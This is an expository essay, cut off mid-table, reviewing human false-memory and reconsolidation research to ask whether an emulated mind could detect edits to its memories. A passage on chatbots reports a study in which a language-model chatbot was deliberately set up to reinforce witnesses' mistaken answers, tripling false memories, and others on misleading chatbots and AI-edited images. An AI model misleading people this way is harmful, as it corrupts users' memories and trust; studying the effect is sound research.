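# What human false-memory and reconsolidation research shows about undetectable memory edits

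## The argument from human memory and the ideas it rests on

Psychologists have spent decades distorting people's memories in the laboratory, and *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) notes that this is relatively easy to do. Some participants misreport a detail of a scene they watched. Others describe a childhood event that never happened, and unless the experimenters correct them, the false memory can last for months or years. Some patients with brain damage give false accounts of their own past without meaning to deceive, a symptom called confabulation.

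These findings can be used to argue that an emulated mind could not rely on introspection to notice edits to its memories. An emulated mind is a hypothetical mind run on a computer by simulating a particular person's brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. A memory edit here is any change made from outside to what a mind will later recall, whether by suggestion, drug or direct rewriting of whatever stores the memory. The argument is that people often fail to notice when a memory has changed, and an emulated mind would remember as people do because it would be a working copy of a person's brain.

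Evidence that people often fail to notice altered memories does not show that an emulated mind could not tell, from the inside, that its memories had been edited. Suppose people noticed one altered memory in five and judged each memory separately. Introspection would then be a poor safeguard, but someone who altered ten memories in the same person would have only about a one-in-ten chance of escaping notice altogether. So it matters how often people notice altered memories and what prompts them to.

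### Emulated minds

The usual starting point for the idea is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford. They propose scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish a brain emulation from a mind emulation, which is detailed enough to produce the experiences of a mind, and from a person emulation, which reproduces one particular mind. An emulated mind is a person emulation in their sense.

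Much depends on the difference between simulation and emulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes. Sandberg and Bostrom first define both terms strictly, for a system whose state *x* changes with input *I* by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and whose output is some function of the state. A second system simulates the first if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if its rule of change is also the same, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. They then loosen the definition, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track the original for long. A good emulation may diverge from the original, provided it stays within the range of what the original might have done under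 the same noise.

The argument's second premise depends mostly on this definition. If an emulation's state changes by the same rules as the brain's, the emulation should recall events and judge those memories as a person does, with the same faults. We couldn't assume the same of a system that only matched a person's outputs.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely invent something plausible. A true emulation, they write, would reach the memory trace itself or report that there was none. The example shows why an emulation's reports would be more reliable than a diary model's, but it gives less reassurance about editing, because an emulation that reads its own traces faithfully will read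 an altered trace just as faithfully.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that running such a copy would require a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its parts change, but not an understanding of how those parts give rise to intelligence. An operator might therefore have a complete emulation without knowing which of its connections store the memory of a given afternoon.

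No emulation of a human exists, so nobody can test the argument on an emulated person, and the evidence has to come from people and laboratory animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Human proofreaders had checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when the data were first released. Lu and colleagues ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but they estimated the wiring from brain scans in blocks three millimetres across, and the model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Zanichelli and colleagues, who review this work, class such models as feasibility studies. As of September 2026, the largest brain map covered the 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, according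 to Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026), which calls modelling the human brain out of reach. Whether even a fly has been emulated is disputed. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a demonstration that viral posts described as a fruit fly "upload", and others in the brain emulation community objected, including in Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*.

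### How remembering works

Psychologists divide memory into the stages of encoding, consolidation and retrieval. Encoding turns an experience into a change in the brain. Consolidation stabilises that change over the following hours and days. The resulting physical change, which stores the particular memory, is called the memory trace, or engram. Retrieval brings the experience back to mind. According to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, every stage is open to interference, so perfect memory is impossible.

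Most memory researchers now hold that a person who remembers an event rebuilds it from what the trace preserves, together with general knowledge and whatever is in mind at the time. People tend to think of retrieval as playback instead. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of awake patients during operations, and he took the scenes that some of them reported as evidence for something close to playback. Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025) write in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* that each act of access leaves a memory subject to change. Some neuroscientists propose more specifically that a recalled memory becomes changeable for some hours and that the brain must store it again, a process called reconsolidation.

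*Brain stimulation and elicited memories* gives an example of how a false memory can arise without any false record. In a dementia test, an examiner reads out three words, rabbit, watch and truck, and later asks the patient to recall them. The patient recalls the first two and hesitates over the third. Eventually the word "bicycle" comes to mind, and he mistakenly decides that he remembers the examiner saying it. An outside influence can therefore either change the memory trace or leave it alone and mislead the person's judgement about where a thought came from.

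Fuzzy-trace theory, a rival account, attributes more of the error to storage. It holds that people store two separate traces of an event. A verbatim trace keeps particulars, such as the red jacket a bank robber wore, and a gist trace keeps the meaning, that someone robbed a bank. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* briefly compares the two accounts and includes the claim that verbatim traces fade faster, so people rely more on gist as time passes. If that is right, people will often fail to notice a change to an old detail, because they have already forgotten the particulars that would contradict it.

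### Judging where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the source monitoring framework, the theory that bears most directly on noticing an edited memory. Source monitoring means judging whether a mental image comes from experience, imagination, or something heard or seen later. The framework's central claim is that memories carry no label stating their origin. People infer the origin from the memory's sensory detail, its place and time, its meaning, its emotion, and any signs of mental effort, such as reasoning. *Monitoring what is real*, a paper on how people confuse imagined events with perceived ones, gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and who may conclude that it came from the radio.

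According to a summary in *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, memories of perceived events usually contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined events contain more signs of thinking. This difference holds only on average, so a richly imagined scene can seem real, and a dull real event can feel like something merely thought about. Still, on this theory, the difference should let people identify the source more often than they would by guessing.

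Johnson and colleagues describe two ways of judging whether a mental image is a real memory. In the quick, "heuristic" way, people consider whether the image has the qualities of a real memory, especially vividness. In the slower, "systematic" way, they consider whether it fits with their other memories and general knowledge. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives an example. You vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, so the memory easily passes the quick check, but then you recall that Frank was out of town that week. Only the slower check could have caught the error. People tend to make that effort when a mistake would have serious consequences, and use only the quick check for most everyday remembering.

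The slower check has its own weakness because it depends on plausibility. A reader may decide that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it suits the paper's politics, without remembering reading it there. *Source memory for advertisements*, which uses this example, adds that such inferences work well only when the world matches expectations. A false memory of something ordinary is therefore more likely to pass the check than a true memory of something odd. By the same reasoning, a crude falsehood should fail. *False memories in forensic psychology* argues that people reject suggestions too blatant to fit into their recollection, and seldom come to remember very strange events for which they have no prior knowledge.

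An edit would get past both checks if it had enough sensory detail, described something likely, and contradicted nothing else the person happened to recall. An experimenter who works by suggestion has to coax the participant into supplying the detail. Someone who could write to the memory trace directly might add the detail themselves, and might also alter the memory of Frank's trip out of town.

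### Remembering, believing and being confident

In ordinary speech, "I remember it" covers three things. The first is a recollection of the event, with images and perhaps sounds. The second is a belief that the event happened, which doesn't require recollection. For example, most people believe they were born in a certain town. The third is the person's degree of confidence, either that the event happened or that the image in mind is a memory of it.

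The standard example of someone recollecting an event without believing it happened is the psychologist Jean Piaget, whose case Greene and colleagues retell. Piaget remembered a man trying to kidnap him as a child, and his nanny fighting the attacker off. As an adult he learned that the nanny had made the story up. He stopped believing in the kidnapping but still saw it vividly in his mind. Researchers call this a nonbelieved memory. Adults who can still picture Santa Claus in the living room have one too. The reverse is a false belief, where someone accepts that a suggested event happened but doesn't recollect it.

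Researchers disagree about how belief in an event relates to memory of it. Drouin and colleagues trace one line of thought from Hyman and Kleinknecht, who proposed that to adopt a false memory, a person must find the event plausible, construct an image or story of it, and then mistake that construction for experience. Mazzoni and colleagues add that the person comes to think the event likely before taking the images for memories. On this nested view, removing the belief should also remove the memory, and experimenters partly rely on this when they correct participants at the end of a study. Piaget's case counts against this view, as does a finding by Scoboria and colleagues, cited by Greene and colleagues, that perceptual and emotional features predict whether people recollect an event, while its plausibility predicts whether they believe in it.

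Experiments have not always separated remembering an event from believing that it happened. In the 1995 "lost in the mall" study, the best-known attempt to give people a false childhood memory, Loftus and Pickrell asked participants to rate how clear each memory was and how confident they were that they would remember more with time. Neither rating measured whether participants thought the event had happened. In a later replication, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues asked participants both whether they remembered each event and whether they believed it had happened. Belief may matter more to anyone worried about memory editing, since it seems to be what changes people's later behavior.

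### What counts as noticing

Noticing can mean unprompted noticing, prompted identification or retraction, and results for one say little about the others.

Unprompted noticing is coming to suspect a memory without any hint that something is wrong. The argument needs this kind of noticing because a mind that relies on introspection has nobody to warn it. It is also the hardest kind to study, since an experimenter who asks "do you doubt any of this?" has already given a hint. Greene and colleagues remark that people often change their minds about a remembered event spontaneously, for instance when others say it happened differently, when it starts to seem implausible, or when they come across contrary information. Only the growing sense of implausibility clearly arises from within.

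Prompted identification means picking out the false memory after being told that one exists. Loftus and Pickrell ended their study by telling participants that one of the childhood events was false and asking which one. Because one of the four stories was invented, a participant guessing at random would be right a quarter of the time.

Retraction is giving up a false memory or belief after being told which one it is. It requires the least introspection, because someone else has identified the error. Some retractions may be politeness towards the researcher, but deference can also make a participant reluctant to contradict a parent who supposedly vouched for the event. Retraction may also be partial. As far as the story goes, Piaget noticed nothing wrong until his nanny confessed, and he then gave up the belief but not the memory.

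### Kinds of edit

Memory edits differ in how easy they are to notice, and the smallest ones alter a single detail. In experiments by Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues, people who had seen a stop sign came to report a yield sign, and people who had seen a green car came to report a blue one. The new detail fits the rest of the scene as well as the original did, so the slower check can't detect the change unless the detail mattered to something else.

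A whole false event is harder to hide than a changed detail. Someone who was lost in a shopping centre at the age of five should have related memories, such as who was there, what the family said afterwards, and whether they were nervous of shops for a while. Each missing memory is a possible clue that the event is false, but an adult who has forgotten most of being five will not expect to find many.

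Someone could also change the emotional response to an event and leave the facts alone, so that a person recalls a car crash accurately but no longer feels afraid. Comparing the memory with other knowledge would not expose the edit, because the content is still true. The person could notice only the change in their own reaction, which may not seem suspicious because people expect fear to fade.

Unlike all of these, deletion leaves no image for either check to examine. Zanichelli and colleagues expect an emulation to report that the trace is absent, but people say "I don't remember" about most of the days they have lived without suspecting tampering, because ordinary forgetting explains it. A deletion would have to be detected from what surrounds it, such as a later memory that refers back to the missing one, or a gap too long for forgetting to explain.

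## Details changed by later information

For about fifty years, psychologists have studied changes to single details of memories, which they have mostly made with words. They show people an event, include a false detail in something the people read or hear afterwards, and then test their memory of the event. The misinformation effect is the tendency to report the false detail as part of the event, and it is easy to produce. One phrase in a questionnaire can be enough to change which road sign people remember, whereas the studies of false childhood events that Drouin and colleagues review mostly used two or three interviews.

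### The three-stage experiment

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, ran the experiment that many later ones copy. They showed 195 students 30 colour slides of an accident, in which a red Datsun pulls up at an intersection, turns right and hits a pedestrian. Roughly half the students saw a stop sign at the intersection and the rest saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions. The 17th asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it waited at the stop sign or, in the other version, the yield sign. The question was about the passing car and mentioned the sign as an established detail. It named the right sign for 95 students and the wrong one for 100. After 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students looked at 15 pairs of slides and chose the slide in each pair they had seen before.

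Among students whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose the correct slide, compared with 41% of the misled students, who did slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The 34-point gap makes the harm look larger than it was, because the comparison group had just read the right answer. In a second experiment, 19 of 30 students (63%) chose correctly after a question that mentioned no sign, compared with 13 of 30 misled students (43%).

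The misled students might have remembered the right sign but gone along with the questionnaire anyway. To check this, Loftus and her co-authors ended the second experiment by explaining its purpose and asking each student which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Only two of the 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong slide (12%) answered both questions correctly. A few others may have been too embarrassed to change their answer, but it seems unlikely that most were knowingly deferring to the questionnaire.

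In a third experiment, 648 students were tested up to a week after seeing the slides. Misleading information reduced accuracy more when students read it just before the test (31.5% correct) than when they read it straight after the slides (46% correct). The researchers presume that a weaker trace is easier to alter, and students who read nothing about a sign were only guessing within two days. Students were generally surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, but those who read the false detail shortly before the test were surer of their wrong ones, so relying on confidence to identify accurate memories would have misled them.

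Some students had no memory of the sign for later information to change. When Loftus and colleagues asked 90 other students to fill in a sketch of the scene right after the slides, 45% put in the correct sign. False information also had a smaller effect with other objects. In a different set of slides, people saw skis leaning against a tree and then read about a shovel. Of these people, 55% still chose correctly, compared with 71% of those who had read nothing false. Loftus and colleagues suggest that someone who reads "shovel" imagines a particular shovel and can reject the test slide because its shovel looks different, whereas stop signs all look alike.

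### How large and how reliable the effect is

*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a preprint, pools 480 studies with 59,079 participants. The average effect is 0.735 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.663 to 0.808). If scores follow a bell curve, the average misled participant does worse than about three-quarters of people who were not misled. An earlier version, with 432 studies, had a similar average of 0.659 but a much wider interval (0.196 to 1.122).

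The effect varies widely, with an estimated standard deviation between results of about 0.83, which is larger than the average effect. Some procedures therefore mislead people very easily and others hardly at all, and the misinformation effect may be a group of related phenomena, according to the preprint. So we can't use the average to predict how often people would adopt a false detail in a new setting.

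Exact repetitions of the classic experiments are much rarer than variations on them. FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists only one replication of the 1978 paper and records it as successful. That replication, *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026), repeated the third experiment online. Participants watched a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto and, in a later session, read statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than the control group.

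To discourage participants from simply going along with what they had read, the team then offered four answers instead of two and had them bet points according to their confidence. The effect got smaller but remained, so some of the people in the simpler version were probably reporting what they had read without remembering it as something they saw.

Loftus reported in 1979 that people were not misled by a detail that blatantly contradicted what they had seen, and that encountering one made them harder to mislead about other things. O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, did not replicate this protective effect in two high-powered experiments. Their paper was a Registered Report, so the journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. The result weakens the case that noticing an obvious memory edit would help a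 person resist subtler ones made with it.

### Whether the original memory survives

A person who saw a stop sign but later reports a yield sign may have lost the original detail permanently, or may still have it stored but find it harder to retrieve. If it is still stored, the right cue could bring it back, and the person would then have two conflicting images to compare. If the new detail has overwritten it, the person cannot recover it by searching their memory, and evidence of the change can only come from another source, such as a photograph or a different memory.

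In 1975 Loftus argued that the new information alters the stored record. By 1978 she and her co-authors conceded that their data could not settle the matter, and explained why it would be hard for any data to do so. Failing to recall the old detail shows very little, because someone who believes that both versions survive can always say the wrong cue was used. Recovering it would show only that this particular detail had survived.

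In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza raised a more basic objection, that the standard test would show a misinformation effect even if nobody's memory had changed. Suppose 100 people see a thief pick up a hammer and later read that it was a screwdriver. Of these, 40 remember the hammer, and 30 of the other 60 remember reading "screwdriver." A control group of 100 reads nothing false, and 40 of them also remember the hammer.

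The standard test asks whether the tool was a hammer or a screwdriver. In the control group, the 40 who remember the hammer answer correctly and the other 60 guess. About 30 of them guess right, so the group scores 70%. In the misled group, the 40 who remember the hammer also answer correctly, but 30 of the other 60 remember reading about a screwdriver and choose it. The remaining 30 guess, and about 15 are right, so the group scores 55%. The false text lowers the score by 15 points without changing anyone's memory of the hammer. If 14 of the 40 also remember reading about the screwdriver and trust the text over their own memory, the score drops to 41%, which happens to match the figure from the 1978 experiment.

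McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore left the suggested item out of the test and asked people to choose between the hammer and something new, such as a wrench. Someone who remembers only the screwdriver can't choose it and must guess. If the memories of the hammer are intact, both groups should score 70%. If the false text has erased half of those memories, 20 of 100 misled people remember the hammer, the other 80 guess, and the group scores 60%.

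| Group | Hammer or screwdriver | Hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 70% | 70% |
| Misled, all memories of the hammer intact | 55% | 70% |
| Misled, half the memories of the hammer erased | 35% | 60% |

On this modified test, misled participants did about as well as the control group. The researchers concluded that the earlier experiments had given no reason to think that misleading information damages the original memory.

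The modified test can miss real damage, though, because lucky guesses hide lost memories. In the example, erasing half of all memories of the hammer lowers the score by only 10 points. A researcher who asked each person one such question would need about 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that drop. Partial damage is even harder to detect, since a faint memory of a hammer may be enough to rule out a wrench. Pooling studies gives a larger sample, and a 1994 meta-analysis by Payne, Toglia and Anastasi found a small but reliable effect even on the modified test. Researchers who timed the answers also found that misled people were as accurate as the control group but slower, whichever option they chose, which suggests some interference that doesn't show up in accuracy scores.

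Robert Belli replied in 1989 with a test that asked about one object at a time. People who never stored the hammer but remember reading "screwdriver" will wrongly deny having seen a hammer and correctly deny having seen a wrench. Accepting the text should therefore reduce their correct answers about the hammer about as much as it increases their correct answers about the wrench. People who lost a memory of the hammer do no better on the wrench, because they would have rejected it anyway. Belli found that correct answers fell more for the hammer than they rose for the wrench, so some people had apparently just accepted the text while others had trouble retrieving what they had seen.

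In a 1990 study, Stephen Lindsay removed the incentive to go along with the story participants had read by telling them, truthfully, that it contained no correct answers to the test. Anyone who knew that a detail came from the story should then have left it out of their answers. When Lindsay made the story hard to distinguish from the slides participants had seen, they still reported details from the story as things they had seen. When he made the two easy to distinguish, participants mostly stopped doing this, but they still recalled fewer of the original details that the story had contradicted. Mistaking the source of a detail and losing access to the original therefore seem to be separate problems.

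None of this shows that a trace was physically overwritten. There is some direct evidence that originals survive, because the misinformation effect has sometimes disappeared when experimenters gave people cues in the same form in which they first met the event. In the newest test, Wiechert and colleagues presented the misleading version before the real event. If people simply report whichever version is more active in memory, the misleading version should still have caused some errors, but the effect vanished. They take this to favour either a single trace that the later information overwrites or a later memory that blocks an earlier one, though they add that the order of events alone could explain the result. The test therefore doesn't settle whether the original can be recovered, because it doesn't distinguish overwriting from blocking.

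### Spotting the conflict

Not everyone accepts the false detail. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, cite as typical two experiments in which about 40% of misled participants answered in line with the misinformation and 60% answered correctly. They propose that people resist a false detail when they notice, as they encounter it, that it conflicts with what they remember. This fits the 1978 finding that misinformation works better after a delay, when there is less memory left to conflict with it. It also fits the finding that more people accept a non-existent moustache when a question mentions it in passing than when the question is about the moustache itself.

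The researchers tested the idea by measuring how long people spent reading. In their first experiment, 180 students saw slides of a man stealing a woman's wallet and then read an account, supposedly by a graduate student whose writing they were to judge. For half of them, the account contained seven altered details, such as a restaurant sign in place of a tavern sign. On a two-choice test, misled students got 44% of these details wrong, against 29% for the others. When students were instead asked where they had come across each detail, the gap shrank to 30% against 23%. On this second test, misled students who had read more slowly placed fewer false details in the slides. Those with five such errors had spent an average of 7.6 seconds on each altered sentence, and those with one error had spent 10.1 seconds. Reading time made no significant difference on the two-choice test, and the researchers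 say they can't explain why.

In two further experiments, the account now contained only one false detail, that the victim's friend had black hair, when the slides showed red hair. Right after the reading, the experimenter asked the students whether they had noticed any discrepancies between the text and the slides. In the first experiment, with 120 students, 12% of the slower readers and 2% of the faster ones mentioned the hair. In the second, the experimenters told another 90 students to read either slowly or quickly, and 11% of the slow group and none of the fast group mentioned it. Because the experimenters had assigned the reading speeds, the slower reading must have caused the extra noticing. In a final experiment, students told to read slowly also resisted the false detail better on the memory test.

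Only about 6% of 210 people across the two experiments mentioned the hair, although they had seen it minutes earlier and the experimenter had just hinted that something might be wrong. Not knowing the hair colour can explain only part of this. In the first experiment, 74% of students who had read nothing false chose the right colour from two options, so about half of them knew it, by the same arithmetic as in the hammer example. Some people may have noticed the error but not thought it worth mentioning, since they believed they were there to judge somebody's prose.

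Misled students also showed little sign of unease later. On the two-choice test, they were more confident in their wrong answers than control students were in theirs. On the test about where each detail came from, they answered faster, in 5.1 seconds on average against 6.2. The paper's interpretation is that they were not resolving a conflict between two versions as they answered. Without help, people seem to notice a conflict mainly when they first meet the false detail, while it is still someone else's statement that they can check against their own memory. A direct change to the memory trace would skip that moment.

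### What warnings do

A warning before or after misinformation gives people a reason to look for a conflict. In a 1982 experiment, Edith Greene, Flynn and Loftus told some participants that the police cadet who had written a report of the event was inexperienced. Participants who heard this before reading the report read more slowly and were more accurate than those who heard nothing, though the misinformation still had some effect. Hearing it afterwards made no difference.

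Later research found late warnings more effective. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, pooled 25 papers in which the warning came after the misinformation and just before the test. They measured the effect of misinformation as an odds ratio, the control group's odds of answering correctly divided by the misled group's. A ratio of 1 means the misinformation had no effect. In experiments that compared warned and unwarned groups directly, the ratio for remembering the original detail was 3.40 without a warning and 1.47 with one. If 80% of a control group answered correctly, these ratios would mean that about 54% of misled people did so without a warning and 73% with one.

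Blank and Launay describe this as a reduction to 43% of the original size, which they get by dividing one ratio by the other. A ratio of 1 means no effect, so it is fairer to compare the logarithms of the ratios, and on that scale about 31% of the effect remains. The same calculation leaves about 47% for their other measure, how often people endorse the false detail. Warnings therefore seem to do more to restore the right answer than to remove the wrong one.

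How specific a warning was made no clear difference across the studies, which used everything from a hint that the account might contain errors to a statement of exactly which detail was false. In 1993, Wright told people that the woman in the slides had not eaten cereal, which almost eliminated the effect, but another study that named the false details had much less success. Warnings that explained why the researchers had planted the misinformation did reliably better, but only three papers used them.

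A warning just before the test comes too late to change how people read or store the false detail, so it can only affect how they search their memory or what they decide to report. If it brings back the right answer, the original memory must have survived, except that on a two-choice test, a warned person who remembers reading "screwdriver" can choose the hammer by elimination. Elimination doesn't work when people have to recall the detail themselves. Yet after a warning, the false detail's remaining effect on memory for the original details did not differ significantly between recall and recognition tests, which suggests that many of the originals had not been overwritten. If an edit replaced the original memory itself, a warning could not bring it back, although it might still make the person doubt what they remember.

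More recent pooled data are partly consistent with this. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* reports that warnings given after the misinformation significantly reduce the effect. General warnings about false news have been less effective.

### False news, chatbots and edited images

Studies of false news, unlike the three-stage experiment, have no original scene. Participants read a made-up report and then say whether they remember the events in it. Greene and Murphy (2020), in *Individual differences in susceptibility to false memories for COVID-19 fake news*, recruited 3,746 people through an Irish news website and showed each of them four true stories and two invented ones. Of the participants, 22.56% reported a clear or vague memory of at least one invented story. About 6% remembered reports that chilli peppers slow the virus, whereas about 25% remembered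 that the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a 2018 scandal over Facebook data. When the researchers later said that some of the stories might be false, participants still rated the app story about as truthful as some of the true ones.

Some of these people may have been remembering real coverage of privacy worries about the app, and others may have said yes to avoid seeming uninformed. People who remembered both true and invented stories named an average of 1.79 places where they had seen each true story and 1.15 for each invented one, which suggests that the false memories were less detailed. A person might catch such a memory through source monitoring, but only if they thought to ask where it came from. There was no significant difference between the experiment's four warning conditions.

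In this study, each extra correct answer on a ten-question quiz about COVID-19 was associated with about 9% fewer false memories, but people who merely rated themselves as well informed had no such advantage. High scorers on a reasoning test also reported fewer false memories, but they reported fewer true ones too, so they may just have been more reluctant to claim any memory. However, *Fake memories* (2024), a meta-analysis of such studies, found no detectable effect of objective knowledge. It found that people with better analytical reasoning and a strong interest in the topic were the least likely to report false memories.

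Since 2024 researchers have also used AI systems to deliver the misinformation. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime. Some of them then answered questions, five of which were misleading, from a written survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot running on a large language model. A control group got no misleading questions. The language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey, and it misled people on 36.4% of the answers they gave it. A week later the number of false memories had not fallen, and people were still more confident in them than the control group was in theirs. The researchers had set up the chatbot to agree with mistaken answers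 and reinforce them, so the result shows what a chatbot can do when it is designed to mislead. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary chatbots distort memory by accident.

In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), the same group had 180 people read an article and then either do nothing further, read a summary of it, or discuss it with a chatbot. The summary and the chatbot each came in an honest and a misleading version. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them more. Each of the five conditions had only about 36 people.

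Pictures can also introduce false details. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a series of images and, after an unrelated task, showed them either the same images again or versions that AI tools had edited, animated, or both. People who saw videos made from edited images reported 2.05 times as many false memories as those who saw the originals twice, and their confidence in those memories was 1.19 times as high. Edited images may work so well because they show the false detail, whereas a sentence leaves people to imagine it. But each group had only 50 people, and McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection applies here too, since someone who takes the later picture for an accurate copy could answer from it while still remembering the original.

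## Whole events that never happened

An implanted memory is a recollection, produced by suggestion, of a whole event that never happened. Psychologists began trying to create such memories in the early 1990s, when some psychotherapy patients were recovering memories of childhood sexual abuse and critics suspected that their therapists had unwittingly suggested them. Research on the misinformation effect couldn't settle the matter, because its participants misremembered details of events they had seen, such as a road sign at an accident. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell wanted to know whether suggestion could create a memory of an entire event.

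Lawyers have long used their 1995 "lost in the mall" study in court. The film producer Harvey Weinstein's lawyers used it to cast doubt on his accusers' memories, and Loftus estimates that she has consulted or testified in about 300 cases involving memory. Psychologists still disagree about how often the procedure works, mostly because they use different criteria for what counts as a false memory.

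### The family-informant procedure

Each of the 24 University of Washington students in Loftus and Pickrell's study took part with a parent or older sibling. The relative privately described three real events from when the student was between four and six, said where the family used to shop and who went along, and confirmed that the student had not got lost in a mall at about the age of five. The researchers then wrote a fourth, false story in which the child got lost in a mall or department store for an extended time, an elderly woman found the child crying, and the family was reunited. Only the shop and the people present varied between students.

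The students received a booklet of the four stories, which they believed had all come from their relative. They wrote down what they remembered of each event, or that they remembered nothing. A week or two later, a researcher interviewed them about all four events, asking for as much detail as they could give. They had a second interview a week or two after that. The researchers waited until the end to tell them that one event was invented.

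Loftus and Pickrell judged that six of the 24 students (25%) had come to remember the invented event, fully or partly. They presented this as proof that a false memory can be implanted, and said they could not estimate how many people were susceptible. They relied on their own reading of what the students said, and did not explain how they told full memories from partial ones or say how many they found of each.

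Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the procedure with 123 adults in Ireland. They preregistered a false-memory rate between 15% and 35% as the criterion for a successful replication. They kept the original design but replaced the paper booklet with an online survey and held the interviews by video call. The researchers worked in pairs so that each participant's interviewer had not recruited them and knew nothing about their childhood.

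The team also screened participants more carefully. They asked each relative whether the participant had ever got lost in a shopping centre or department store, and how sure they were. They excluded anyone whose relative said "yes" or gave an unsure "no". This removed 63 people, about a third of those who started, which shows how ordinary the invented event is.

One participant read that at age five they had run ahead into Dunnes Stores in Charleville to choose sweets, couldn't find their mother and started crying, and that an elderly lady had helped them. In another version, which Greene and colleagues print, the child went off to look at the Lego in a toy shop. The interviewers gave participants small pieces of these stories instead of reading them aloud, and encouraged those who remembered nothing to imagine and speculate. One suggested prompt was "Think about it a bit more, it might come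 back to you".

Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025) point out in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* that several features of this procedure push people towards accepting the story. The story gives participants a plot, so they need only fill in the gaps. They think it comes from a relative who was there and has no reason to deceive them. It follows true stories that they may already have recognised, and they have to try to recall it three times. Each attempt adds imagery, which, on the source monitoring account, people may eventually mistake for experience.

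### What the replication found

Murphy and her colleagues classified each participant's account of the invented event as a full memory, a partial memory or no memory. In a full memory, the person substantially remembered the event and guessed at minor details at most. A partial memory required some element of remembering, however small. Speculation alone didn't count as remembering, so if someone couldn't recall the incident but imagined they "would have been really upset", their account was classified as no memory.

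The published examples show how much room these definitions leave for judgment. In the full memory, the person describes searching the aisles, becoming anxious and crying on finding their mother, but doesn't remember the elderly lady. In the partial memory, the person vaguely recalls that the lady was nice and that they were relieved to see their mother again. Two researchers coded each account independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.60 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

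| Stage | Full false memories | Partial false memories | Participants with either | True events remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booklet | 2 | 16 | 15% | 75% |
| First interview | 5 | 19 | 19% | 82% |
| Second interview | 10 | 33 | 35% | 87% |

By the second interview, the researchers had coded 43 of the 123 participants as having a false memory, 8% full and 27% partial. In the 1995 study, the rate stayed about the same from booklet to final interview. Murphy and colleagues think their interviewers' encouragement to imagine may explain the rise in their study. But memories of true events also became more frequent, so some of the increase may come from people saying more when pressed.

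About 77% of the false memories were partial, compared with 31% of the memories of true events. Participants also found the false memories harder to recall and rated their clarity at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for true events. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the difference, because many of the true events were stories the family often told, and such stories get clearer with retelling. The researchers had asked relatives to avoid them.

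At the end of the second interview, before explaining the deception, the interviewers asked participants whether they remembered each event. Only 17 people (14%) said they remembered getting lost. The interviewers asked those who said no whether they believed it had happened, and 64 people (52% of the whole sample) said they did. In total, 66% either remembered the invented event or believed it had happened.

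Murphy and colleagues report a kappa of 0.46 for the agreement between their coding and participants' answers about remembering. If both measures were split into memory and no memory, that figure fits only if all 17 people who said they remembered the event were among the 43 coded as having a false memory. The other 26 people coded as having a false memory told the interviewer that they did not remember the event. By the same arithmetic, about 19 of those 26 believed that it had happened, and about seven did not.

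Some of the 17 may have been remembering something real that their relative had forgotten. Three people reported a memory in the booklet, said at the end that they remembered the event, and still claimed to remember it after the researchers told them it was invented. Leaving them out lowers the coded rate from 35% to 33%, and the self-reported rate from 14% to about 11%. Eight of the 17 had reported a memory in the booklet, before any interview, so the interviews can account for at most the other nine.

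### Other events and stronger methods

Ira Hyman, Stephen Porter, Kimberley Wade and their respective co-authors used the same basic design to suggest other events. Relatives again supplied true events for comparison, except in the photograph studies. Drouin and colleagues review this work, and the table shows the main results.

| Study | Participants | Invented event | Participants coded as having a false memory |
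|---|---|---|---|
| Hyman and others, 1995, first experiment | 20 | A clown at a birthday party, or a night in hospital | None at the first interview, 20% at the second |
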